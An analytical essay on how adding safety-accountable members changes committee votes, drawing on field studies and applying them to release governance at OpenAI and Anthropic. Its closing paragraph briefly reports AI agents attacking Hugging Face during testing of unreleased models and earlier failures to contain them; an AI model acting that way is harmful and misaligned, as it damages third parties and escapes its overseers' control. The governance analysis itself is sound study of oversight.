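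In a ten-month forecasting tournament, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their methods, both or neither (*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, 2017). Forecasters who answered for accuracy made better predictions than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Answering for methods did more to help people share useful knowledge.

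Forecasters could learn from many questions whose answers soon became known. A release committee makes fewer decisions and may never find out that a model it approved was dangerous. The older advice to hold people responsible for their methods therefore seems more suitable for releases. However, a committee could get some of the same kind of feedback by regularly predicting test results and checking its predictions.

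### Varying the number of accountable members

No published experiment appears to vary the share of accountable members in a group while keeping the voting rule fixed, so the central question for an AI lab has no direct experimental answer. Goeree and Yariv varied whether members' interests conflicted, and Mattozzi and Nakaguma studied members with different biases, but neither pair made some members accountable for harm and varied how many there were.

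A simple experiment could form committees of five, always require three votes for approval, and randomly choose between zero and five members to lose money if the group approved something harmful. Choosing these members at random would separate the effect of accountability from the effects of expertise and personal concern about safety, which are mixed together in real appointments.

The number of participants an experiment would need depends on which prediction it tests. In the fixed-probability model, the first accountable member lowers the chance of release from 94 to 88 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this fall at the 5 percent significance level, an experimenter would need about 330 committees with no accountable member and 330 with one. If each committee voted once, that would take about 3,300 people, more than ten times as many as Renes and Visser recruited.

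Directly detecting the rise in false approvals under unanimity, from 1.5 to 1.8 percent, would take about 40,000 votes on dangerous models by each kind of committee. Tracking individual members' votes would be far more practical. About 380 votes by ordinary members with bad signals, in each kind of committee, could show whether they vote yes 28 percent of the time instead of 19. This assumes that every vote is independent, so an experimenter who asked the same people to vote repeatedly would need more votes.

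It would be much cheaper to test whether ordinary members leave the checking to an accountable colleague. In the earlier illustration, leaving it to the colleague raised false approvals from 32 to 85 percent. Fewer than 20 committees of each kind should be enough to detect an increase that large, provided participants could choose how carefully to examine the evidence.

Even a well-run experiment would use penalties much smaller than the loss of a career. Renes and Visser's participants earned an average of about €21 in 2015 and €25 in 2023 for a session of around two hours. If heavier blame can suddenly stop all releases, as in the earlier model of blame for yes votes, experimenters who tried only mild penalties could find a small effect and not learn that heavier ones stop releases altogether.

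Students may also differ from directors, who have more experience and are chosen partly for their views. Directors might be better at working out what a colleague's vote means, or more practised at avoiding blame.

Most experiments also keep one decision from affecting the next. Renes and Visser's participants stayed with the same partner for 17 or 30 rounds, but the software shuffled the labels so that evaluators couldn't follow anyone from round to round. A director, however, builds a reputation over years and keeps voting with the same people. She may accept a release she doubts in return for stricter tests of the next model, or object to a minor release to show management that she is willing to oppose a major one.

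## Voting records of committees outside AI

Outside experiments, organisations usually choose committee members for a reason. A company that appoints a strict director may already have been cautious, so comparing strict and lenient boards can overstate the director's effect. Choosing members by lottery avoids this problem. Italy and Spain did this on a large scale for the committees that decided which academics could become professors.

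### Adding women to academic committees

*Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) covers about 100,000 applications to national committees in Italy and Spain, which had about 8,000 members in total. Academics in both countries needed approval from the committee in their field before a university could promote them. Italian committees had five members and needed four votes to approve a candidate, while Spanish committees had seven members and decided by majority. About a third of the committees had no women, another third had one, and very few had a female majority.

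The lottery alone doesn't make all the committees comparable, because committees in fields with many female professors tend to draw more women. Bagues and colleagues therefore calculated how many women each committee could expect to draw, and compared committees that had the same expected number but drew different numbers. Some members resigned later, so the main comparison uses the committees as the lottery first drew them.

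In Italy, 35 percent of female candidates succeeded, compared with 38 percent of male candidates. In Spain, the figures were 11 and 12 percent. Each additional woman on a committee widened the gap in Italy by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. In Spain, the effect was close to zero, between a narrowing of 0.5 points and a widening of 1 point. If female members had favoured women and nobody had reacted to them, each additional woman should have narrowed the gap. Judging by the candidates' publications, committees with more women didn't choose better or worse researchers.

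The one exception was Spanish committees considering full professorships, where each extra woman improved women's relative chances by about 1.7 points. Bagues and colleagues can't tell whether this was due to chance. They also looked at 16 groups of disciplines in each country, and none of the 32 estimates differed clearly from zero after they adjusted for the number of comparisons.

Italy published every member's vote, and those votes show how the gap widened. Female members were 0.7 points more likely than male members to support a female candidate, a difference that could be due to chance. Each extra woman on the committee made the men 1.2 points less likely to support a female candidate, relative to a male one.

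These figures imply that replacing one man with a woman adds 0.007 expected votes for a female candidate through the new member's own vote, and subtracts about 0.048, roughly seven times as much, through the reactions of the four remaining men. Both figures are imprecise. The men's reaction is barely statistically significant, and in a simpler version of the analysis it is 0.8 points and not significant.

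Discussion may also have hidden some of the disagreement between men and women on the committees. In an earlier version of the paper, Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2015) report that 83 percent of the Italian decisions were unanimous. They also cite a study of the Spanish judiciary in which female candidates were less likely to win posts when a lottery assigned them to a committee that included women.

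Bagues and colleagues suggest that men on an all-male committee may feel obliged to guard against sexism, and feel freer to be critical once a woman is present. Alternatively, her presence may make them more conscious of being men. The data can't separate these explanations. Kim de Laat, in a research brief with the same title as the paper, warns that men may leave concerns about fairness to the women. That would resemble the earlier illustration in which ordinary members leave the checking to an accountable colleague, but it is an interpretation that the votes don't establish.

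The effect also depended on how well members could judge the candidates. In Italy, extra women on the committee made no clear difference when members' research was close to the candidate's. When it was further away, each extra woman lowered women's relative chances by about 3.6 points in Italy and 1.8 in Spain. Members may pay more attention to who else is on the committee when they find the evidence hard to assess. That would be a concern when directors read a technical safety report.

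### What a change in gender can reveal about accountability

Women on these committees faced no special penalty for rejecting a good female candidate, so they were not accountable in the way a safety-accountable member is, and they voted much as the men did. The lottery therefore shows whether existing members respond to a newcomer, but not how a personal penalty would change the newcomer's own vote. The lottery is still relevant because the proof that accountable members can only reduce releases assumes that their colleagues don't respond.

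An accountable member's effect also depends on how strongly her colleagues react. In the first committee example, one accountable member lowered the chance of release from 94 to 88 percent. If her four colleagues each became 1.2 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the chance of release would rise to 89 percent, undoing about a fifth of her effect, whereas the 7-point rise in the earlier example reversed it.

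Because everyone would know why an openly safety-accountable member was on the committee, she might provoke a stronger reaction than the Italian women did, or other members might take her warnings more seriously. Bagues and colleagues caution that people chosen to represent a group may behave differently from people who happen to belong to it.

The results also can't show what happens when women hold a majority of the votes. Bagues and colleagues found no sign that the effect changed direction as the number of women rose, but nearly all the variation was between committees with no women and committees with a minority of women.

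Some candidates in the same lotteries drew a committee member with a more personal interest in their success. A co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chance of approval by 4.7 percentage points in Italy and 12.8 in Spain, more than doubling the usual rate there. A former doctoral adviser raised it by 9 points in Spain. One member with a personal interest can evidently influence a committee of five or seven, although a co-author may also know of strengths in the candidate that the other members don't.

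### Adding accomplished researchers

In theory, a distinguished member could lead her colleagues to work either less or more. In *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, Makany and Zinovyeva (2026) used the Italian lottery to find out which happened.

Replacing an average member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger lowered a candidate's chance of approval by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 37 percent. The other members became about 2 percentage points less likely to vote yes. The whole committee became stricter, and Makany and Zinovyeva found that the better-published members were no stricter than their colleagues when voting on the same candidate. The committee also gave more weight to the impact of a candidate's work and less to the number of publications.

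Members also appear to have worked harder when a better-published colleague was on the committee. Each member had to write a report on every candidate, and with such a colleague present, members wrote about 20 more words per report (the average report had 182) and used rarer words. The better-published members' own reports were about as long as anyone else's.

Report length is a rough measure of effort, since a long report can be careless. But the reports were also longer when one vote decided a candidate's outcome, which suggests that members wrote more when they had thought more. This is evidence against the assumption that people leave the work to a strong colleague, at least where each must publish a written assessment.

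The stricter committees also seem to have chosen better. The people they approved went on to receive more citations, and approved associate professors were about 1 percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, from a base of 17 percent. A higher bar alone could produce this by removing the weakest candidates. Makany and Zinovyeva therefore compared the stricter committees' choices with only the unanimous approvals of the more lenient ones, so that both groups had approved a similar share of applicants. The citation advantage shrank slightly but remained. On a release committee, the equivalent would be approving fewer models that should have been held back, while releasing the same share overall.

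Each additional top researcher made a committee stricter, with no sign that the effect reversed as their number grew. The estimates suggest that later additions might matter less than the first, but they are too imprecise to establish this. This is the closest field evidence on how an effect changes with the number of members of a certain kind, though these members differ from their colleagues in expertise, not in what they have to lose.

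In the two Italian studies, male members became less supportive of female candidates when women joined, while members of both sexes became stricter when accomplished researchers joined. One possible reason for the difference is that colleagues saw the researchers as authorities on the quality of the work and wanted their respect. If so, a safety-accountable member may have more influence than her single vote suggests when the others admire her technical judgment, and less when they see her mainly as the representative of a cause.

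However, able members may not stay. Serving on a committee reduced researchers' publications by about 20 percent of a typical year's output. Members with a publication record one standard deviation stronger were 3.4 percentage points less likely to volunteer again, from a base of 19 percent. Personal liability could similarly deter people with the best reputations from serving on release committees, if they are unwilling to risk those reputations.

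### Directors who vote against management

Evidence on accountability itself comes from China, where a 2004 rule made companies disclose how their independent directors voted. Regulators can punish these directors if a decision harms public shareholders, and a reputation for diligence can bring them seats on other boards. But management often influences whether they keep their current seats.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected the votes on 859 proposals that drew dissent between 2004 and 2012. They compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies, boards and proposals couldn't explain the results. Younger directors, who have more of their careers ahead of them, dissented more often. So did directors who had more reputation to lose, because they held more board seats or had more press coverage that was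 favourable or neutral.

Directors in their first three-year term dissented less than those in their second. Chinese rules allow only two terms at a company, so second-term directors don't risk losing reappointment by dissenting. Accountability to the outside world and accountability to management thus seem to have opposite effects on the same director's votes, as in the models where members face penalties for both harm and delay.

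Dissent rarely stopped a proposal, because approval takes a majority of the board and the law requires only a third of the seats to be independent. On a board of nine with three independent directors, all three can object and still lose six to three. But outsiders did react to dissent. Press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of the dissent. The share price fell by an average of 2.6 percent, banks reduced credit, and regulators took more enforcement action. A dissenting member of a release committee could have a similar influence only if someone published her vote.

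Open disagreement was also very rare. A survey of 204 companies found that boards met about 7.4 times a year and considered 3.6 proposals per meeting. At that rate, the 2,494 companies listed in 2012 would have voted on about 66,000 proposals that year alone, but only 859 proposals drew dissent in nine years. Directors may have settled many objections before the vote, or kept them to themselves.

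Seeing others punished also seems to change how people vote. According to *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Chinese independent directors became more likely to vote against management after regulators penalised another director in their network for negligence. The effect lasted a long time and was stronger when the two directors shared personal characteristics. The observing directors' legal duties presumably hadn't changed, so punishment probably just seemed more real to them. An AI company's directors might respond the same way if a court held a director elsewhere liable.

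Studies disagree on whether directors benefit from being careful. Jiang and colleagues found that directors who dissented later held more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of sanctions. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that vigilant directors in China tended to lose directorships and went unrewarded in the long run, possibly because companies prefer lax monitors. If this second finding is right, boards could gradually lose the members whom an accountability rule was meant to encourage.

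*Independent Director Reputation Incentives* uses a measure closer to the share of accountable members on a board. Directors with several seats value some more than others. When more of a company's independent directors ranked their seat there highly, the company took fewer actions that hurt shareholders. The result holds after statistical adjustments for how companies and directors choose each other, but the study did not assign directors at random. The result also concerns harm to shareholders, who may profit from a release that endangers other people.

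### Legislators with sons of draft age

In *No Kin in the Game* (2023), McGuirk, Hilger and Miller studied votes on conscription in the US Congress during the twentieth-century wars for which the country drafted soldiers. They compared legislators who had draft-age sons with legislators who had daughters of the same age. Parents don't choose a child's sex, so which of these legislators had a personal stake in the vote was close to random.

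Having a son of draft age reduced legislators' votes for conscription by 10 to 17 percent. Their support recovered once the son was too old for the draft, so a lasting difference in political views is unlikely to explain the effect. This is probably the best field evidence that a personal stake changes how an official votes on a dangerous policy. These legislators fit the definition of a member who suffers personally if the decision does harm, but they aren't accountable in the usual sense, because a legislator would lose a son through bad luck and not because anyone held him responsible.

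The effect seems small given that a child's life is at stake. If it carried over to a release committee, a member with a similar stake would have a 66 to 72 percent chance of voting yes, down from 80 percent. The first committee example assumed a fall to 40 percent. On a five-member committee with majority rule, one such member would lower the chance of release from 94 percent to 92 or 93 percent, and five would lower it to between 79 and 86 percent.

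Colleagues' reactions also matter more when the effect on the member's own vote is weaker. If the other four each became 1.2 percentage points more likely to vote yes, as much as the Italian men shifted, they would cancel between two-fifths and two-thirds of the first safety-accountable member's effect. This is only a rough guide to scale, because legislators' votes on a wartime draft differ greatly from professors' votes on promotions. It suggests that quite small reactions could matter, because real personal stakes may also have fairly small effects.

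### Panels that judge new drugs

FDA advisory panels resemble release committees more closely, because they weigh a product's benefits against harms that the evidence may have missed. Research on their members mostly concerns those with a financial interest in approval, such as consultants to the drug's maker. If accountability for harm makes members stricter, a financial interest in approval should make them more lenient.

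Committee members' financial interests seem to affect their votes in some cases. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that members with financial ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who also had ties to its competitors were not, possibly because the competing interests cancel out.

These votes seldom decided the outcome, however. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) recounted the votes from meetings between 2001 and 2004 without the members who had conflicts of interest, and the result didn't change at any meeting. Most panels weren't divided closely enough for a few votes to change the result.

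A recount that excludes conflicted members' votes assumes that the remaining members would have voted the same way if those colleagues had never been there. The Italian committees give some reason to doubt this. A consultant who praises a drug before the vote may persuade other members, and subtracting her vote from the total does not remove her influence on theirs.

The FDA's record fits the view that responsibility encourages caution. Its advisory panels only give advice, while the FDA makes the decision and takes most of the blame if a drug turns out to be dangerous. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the FDA departed from its panels' advice in about a fifth of cases between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the panel in about three-quarters of those. But the FDA also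 has its own reviewers and must apply legal standards, so blame may not be the main reason it was stricter.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks are comparable to AI labs in that their mistakes can harm outsiders. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, rated large US banking companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive and whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and had an independent member with banking experience.

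Banks with higher ratings before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher rating in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. A safety committee would care about these outcomes, and few other studies measure harm instead of votes. The rating combines several features, though, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding one accountable member. A highly paid risk officer also has authority over daily business, which a committee member usually lacks.

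The larger difficulty is that cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers. Suppose there are 50 cautious banks, of which 2 percent fail in a crisis, and 50 bold ones, of which 10 percent fail. Suppose also that 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, and that the officers have no effect. On average, 3.6 percent of the banks with strong officers will fail, against 8.4 percent of the others. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that a strong officer cuts the risk of failure by more than half.

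Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences in culture, but not of every change within a bank. For example, a new chief executive who wants a safer bank might promote the risk officer and stop the riskiest lending in the same year, and the lending decision could account for all of the improvement.

The error can also go the other way, so that a real effect is understated. A bank that has just made terrible loans may hire a strong risk officer, whose first years will look disastrous as those loans fail. Managers may also withhold doubtful proposals from strict members, as in the earlier example of agenda control, so that the members' effect does not show in the votes. Jiang and colleagues compared votes on the same proposal partly to avoid this error.

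Comparing directors' votes on the same proposal can show which members object, but it can't measure any effect those members have on all their colleagues equally, or on management's decision to make the proposal. To measure those effects, a researcher needs committee members to be assigned almost at random. The academic lotteries did this for gender and expertise, and the sex of legislators' children provided similar random variation in personal stakes. No comparable lottery seems to have assigned accountability for harm.

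| Setting | What varied | Random assignment? | Effect on the member's own vote | Effect on the group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian professorships (Bagues and colleagues) | Number of women | Yes, by lottery | Women 0.7 points more likely than men to support a woman; could be chance | Each extra woman lowered women's relative success by 1.8 points |
| Spanish professorships (Bagues and colleagues) | Number of women | Yes, by lottery | n/a | No clear effect overall |
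| Italian professorships (Makany and Zinovyeva) | Members' publication records | Yes, by lottery | No stricter than colleagues judging the same candidate | Approval fell by 1.5 points for each standard deviation in one member's record |
| Chinese company boards (Jiang and colleagues) | Directors' age, reputation and term | No; compares votes on the same proposal | Younger, better-known and second-term directors dissented more | Dissent rarely stopped a proposal |
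| Chinese company boards (*Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*) | Penalty for another director in the network | No | More votes against management | n/a |
| US Congress (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller) | Son or daughter of draft age | Nearly, through the child's sex | 10 to 17 percent fewer votes for conscription | Depends on how close the vote was |
| FDA drug panels (Pham-Kanter; Lurie and colleagues) | Financial ties to drug makers | No | More favourable if the only ties were to the drug's maker | Excluding conflicted members changed no outcome |
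| US banks (Ellul and Yerramilli) | Strength of risk officer and risk committee | No; compares banks with themselves over time | n/a | Lower risk of extreme losses |

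## How AI labs decide on releases, compared with the models

Most of the models and experiments so far involve one committee that votes once on each proposal. AI labs divide release decisions among staff, executives and directors, and they publish little about how these groups vote.

### The path to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and advises management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Management can accept or reject this advice under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees management's decision.

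The framework doesn't list the SAG's members. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, chaired the group and that its leadership rotated in one-year terms. The members work for OpenAI, so the managers they advise can affect their careers.

The SSC once had a similar weakness. When OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, six of its nine members, including Altman, worked for the company, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 it became a committee of outside directors that could, together with the full board, delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists its members as Zico Kolter, the chair and a professor of machine learning; Nakasone; Adam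 D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. It still had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). If nobody has left since, Christiano's arrival brought the number to five.

OpenAI also has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation's board has eleven members, counting Christiano, and nine of them make up the entire board of the for-profit company. Kolter and Christiano can observe the company board's meetings but can't vote there.

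### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI restructured its commercial arm in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026) goes through one by one.

On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The SSC has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on these matters, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings. The company must also give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs and publish a yearly report on the company's progress toward the mission. Within a year, the company must ensure that a second director, besides the SSC's chair,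 sits only on the Foundation's board.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was falling short of several of these promises. It found no public evidence that the SSC, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff to oversee the company. At a trial in May, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The campaign also complained that OpenAI had never published the contract that defines the SSC's powers, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

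Another complaint is that the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, predates the two-board structure and doesn't mention the SSC's power to halt a release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. The campaign regards it as a weaker substitute. For example, only the older document makes the SAG responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, but California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the newer one.

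OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered these criticisms point by point. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the older policy as covering practices that go beyond the law. Christiano's appointment seems to meet one of the campaign's demands. The OpenAI Foundation made him a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the company's board, as the promise of a second Foundation-only director requires.

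Even a strictly enforced fine would do little to make committee members accountable, because the company would pay it. A million dollars is also trivial for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's public documents give more detail about who controls the company than about who approves a release. According to an early account, the board had final responsibility for approving new frontier models. Later versions of the company's safety policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board before going ahead. The current arrangement may be different.

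Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use those votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

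The board had seven seats in early October 2026, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) set out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had filled three of its four seats with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

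The Trust can't directly stop a release or dismiss the chief executive. It acts by choosing directors (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). In October it had four trustees: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national-security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and an astrophysicist. UA.News reported the astrophysicist's appointment in *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees the Trust as serving good corporate governance, not AI safety, and reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

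The vacant board seat could matter more than a single vote usually would, because the chief executive breaks ties. If the board voted on a release and the three Trust-elected directors opposed it while the other three supported it, the chief executive could approve it. A fourth opponent would defeat it by four votes to three. If each Trust-elected director instead voted yes with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.8, as in the first committee example, filling the seat with a fourth Trust-elected director would lower the chance of release from 77 to 66 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, and no one outside the company knows how its directors would vote.

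Even less is public about the AI labs at Google and Meta. Neither company appears to have published the members or voting rule of a committee that approves releases. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers how the lab identifies and reduces severe risks. Both labs are part of much larger companies, whose directors also oversee advertising and many other businesses.

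In the table, "not public" means that no public document appears to settle the point, and "presumably" marks an inference from how companies usually work.

| Body | Members | Who appoints and removes them | Power over releases | Voting rule | If it doesn't act | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Staff; names not public | Presumably management | Advises management | Not public | Not public | Staff reports on capabilities and safeguards |
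| OpenAI's management | Altman and other executives | Presumably the company's board | Accepts or rejects the SAG's advice | Not public | Presumably no release | SAG |
| SSC | 5, if nobody has left | Presumably the Foundation's board | Can require safeguards, delay or halt | Not public | Not public | Management briefings; safety staff |
| Foundation's board | 11 | Presumably itself | Chooses the company's directors; oversees through the SSC | Not public | Not public | SSC and management |
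| OpenAI's company board | 9 | Foundation | Oversees management | Not public | Not public | Management |
| Anthropic's responsible officers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Presumably the board | Decided releases under earlier policies | Not public | Presumably no release | Staff tests |
| Anthropic's board | 7 seats, 1 vacant | Trust (4 seats), shareholders (3) | Oversees the company; its current role in releases is not public | Majority; chief executive breaks ties | Not public | Presumably management |
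| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 seats, 4 filled | Its own trustees | Indirect, through the board | Not public | Doesn't stop a release | Not public |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Presumably staff tests |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### Counting the accountable members

Every director has a reputation to lose, and every director of OpenAI has a legal duty to its mission when deciding on safety. If either is enough to make someone safety-accountable, every member of the SSC and of both boards already is, and OpenAI couldn't raise the share.

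That count overstates what some directors have at stake. The Foundation's board can remove the company's directors, but those same directors hold nine of the eleven seats on the Foundation's board. A stricter test counts only people who sit on the Foundation's board and not the company's, since they owe nothing to stockholders. Another test counts directors without commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *Not For Private Gain* lists six directors who have such ties, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major OpenAI customer.

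| Who counts as accountable | SSC | Foundation's board | Company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a legal duty to the mission on safety | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Directors of the Foundation only | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Directors with no listed commercial ties | 4 of 5 | 5 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

The last row assumes that Christiano, who joined after the campaign made its list, has no such ties. A director without commercial ties has less to gain from a launch, but isn't necessarily accountable for safety.

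Under both stricter tests, the share is higher on the SSC than on the company's board. A new member who raises the SSC's share might therefore change little if the company's directors actually make the decision. If the SSC decides by majority vote, the two Foundation-only directors can't block a release on their own.

At Anthropic, the Trust chose three of the six sitting directors and both members of the safety and risk committee. The trustees, who have no money at stake, could in principle remove them after a harmful release. But Anthropic's directors must balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose. OpenAI has a stricter rule, which excludes stockholders' financial interests from safety decisions.

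### Groups that decide one after another

In the committee models, everyone votes at the same time, but OpenAI's groups act one after another. A dangerous AI model is therefore released only if none of the groups stops it.

Suppose the SAG recommends releasing 30 percent of dangerous models, management always follows its advice, and the SSC lets through half of the dangerous models it receives. Then 15 percent of dangerous models reach the public. If adding safety-accountable members to the SSC leads it to let through only 30 percent, the share reaching the public falls to 9 percent. But if the SAG starts relying on the stricter SSC to catch its mistakes and recommends releasing 60 percent of dangerous models, that share rises to 18 percent. The new members make the public safer only if the SAG recommends releasing less than half of dangerous models.

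This is the earlier problem of colleagues leaving the checking to someone else, except that here they sit on a different committee from the people they rely on. The SAG could also become stricter, since its members may not want directors to overturn their advice. The Italian professors wrote longer reports when they served with an accomplished colleague, which gives some reason to expect this, but they sat on the same committee as that colleague and had to publish their reports.

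Because the groups act in sequence, an SSC member can read the SAG's advice before she votes, which also reduces the guesswork that causes the reversal in the jury model. She learns less from management's approval, because executives who want to launch almost everything will approve dangerous models nearly as often as safe ones.

### An unpublished rule

Each committee model specifies how many votes a release needs. Outsiders don't know that number for the SSC, or whether a release goes ahead if the committee doesn't act. A contractual right to approve the company's actions suggests that a release must wait for the committee, while a power to halt a release suggests that it goes ahead unless the committee objects.

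The difference matters especially because OpenAI seems to have added Christiano without removing anyone. The earlier proof that accountable members can only reduce releases covers replacing a member, not adding one. For example, a committee might have three ordinary members, who each have a 0.8 chance of voting yes as before, and one accountable member, whose chance is still 0.4, and then add a second accountable member.

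| Rule | Chance of release with four members | Chance of release with five members |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must approve | 67% | 77% |
| A majority must object to stop it | 93% | 77% |
| Everyone must approve | 20% | 8% |

When release needs approval from a majority, adding a cautious fifth member to a committee of four makes release more likely, because three yes votes are still enough and the new member might cast one of them. If release goes ahead unless a majority objects, the new member makes it less likely, because she might cast the third objection.

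The SSC may decide by consensus, and Christiano's views may carry more weight than one vote, so this isn't a prediction about him. But without knowing the SSC's decision rule, an outsider couldn't say whether adding a member would lead to more releases or fewer, even if they knew exactly how cautious each member was.

### Evidence that members share

In the jury model, each member has separate evidence, but the SSC's members share most of theirs. They receive briefings from management and regular technical reports, and they meet representatives of OpenAI's safety and security teams.

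In the earlier example of five members with separate evidence, majority voting raised accuracy from 70 to 84 percent. If all five instead follow one briefing that is right 70 percent of the time, the committee is also right 70 percent of the time, and adding members doesn't help. Making members accountable for safety doesn't by itself correct errors in the evidence they share. If the tests find nothing wrong with 6 out of 20 dangerous models, a committee made up entirely of accountable members can stop those 6 only by refusing models with clean results, most of which may be safe.

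Shared evidence, like discussion, makes the reversal under unanimity less likely. Raising the share of accountable members is then less likely to backfire, but it will probably also help the board catch fewer dangerous models than it would if each member had her own evidence.

Members can get some separate evidence by talking to staff. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC and the SAG that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also asked for clear rules on working with outside experts. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is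 right about the dismissals, employees who believe the three were fired for raising concerns may tell directors less.

Directors also need to know which employees to ask. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the company says the team remains. If several teams now share the work, a part-time director without staff could find it harder to notice that nobody has run an important test.

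### Releases that never reach the committee

The committee models also assume a fixed list of proposals, but a lab's management can change the list. Suppose management is considering 20 releases, 8 of them risky. It sends all 20 to the committee, which blocks 2 of the risky ones and approves the other 18, or 90 percent, so 6 risky models reach the public.

Accountable members then join, and management holds back 5 risky models because it expects objections. The committee sees 15 proposals, 3 of them risky. It blocks 1 risky model and approves the other 14 proposals, or 93 percent of the total, so 2 risky models reach the public. The committee has become more effective, because risky releases have fallen by two-thirds, but its higher approval rate makes it look slightly more lenient.

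Management could also respond by releasing those 5 models without sending them to the committee, perhaps as minor updates or limited trials. The table compares the two responses.

| | Before the new members | Management drops 5 risky models | Management releases 5 risky models without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the committee sees | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Proposals it approves | 18 (90%) | 14 (93%) | 14 (93%) |
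| Risky models the public gets | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The committee's record is the same in the last two columns, but the public gets 2 risky models in one case and 7 in the other. The total number of releases, including those that bypassed the committee, would distinguish the two cases. In this example, the totals are 14 and 19, respectively.

A company has some discretion over what needs review. Obsolete recounted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because, according to OpenAI, it wasn't a frontier model. The unpublished definition of safety and security could allow similar discretion over what goes to the SSC. A committee that reviews only public releases would also miss dangers that arise earlier. Agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, and Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the SSC had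 heard about earlier failures to contain them.

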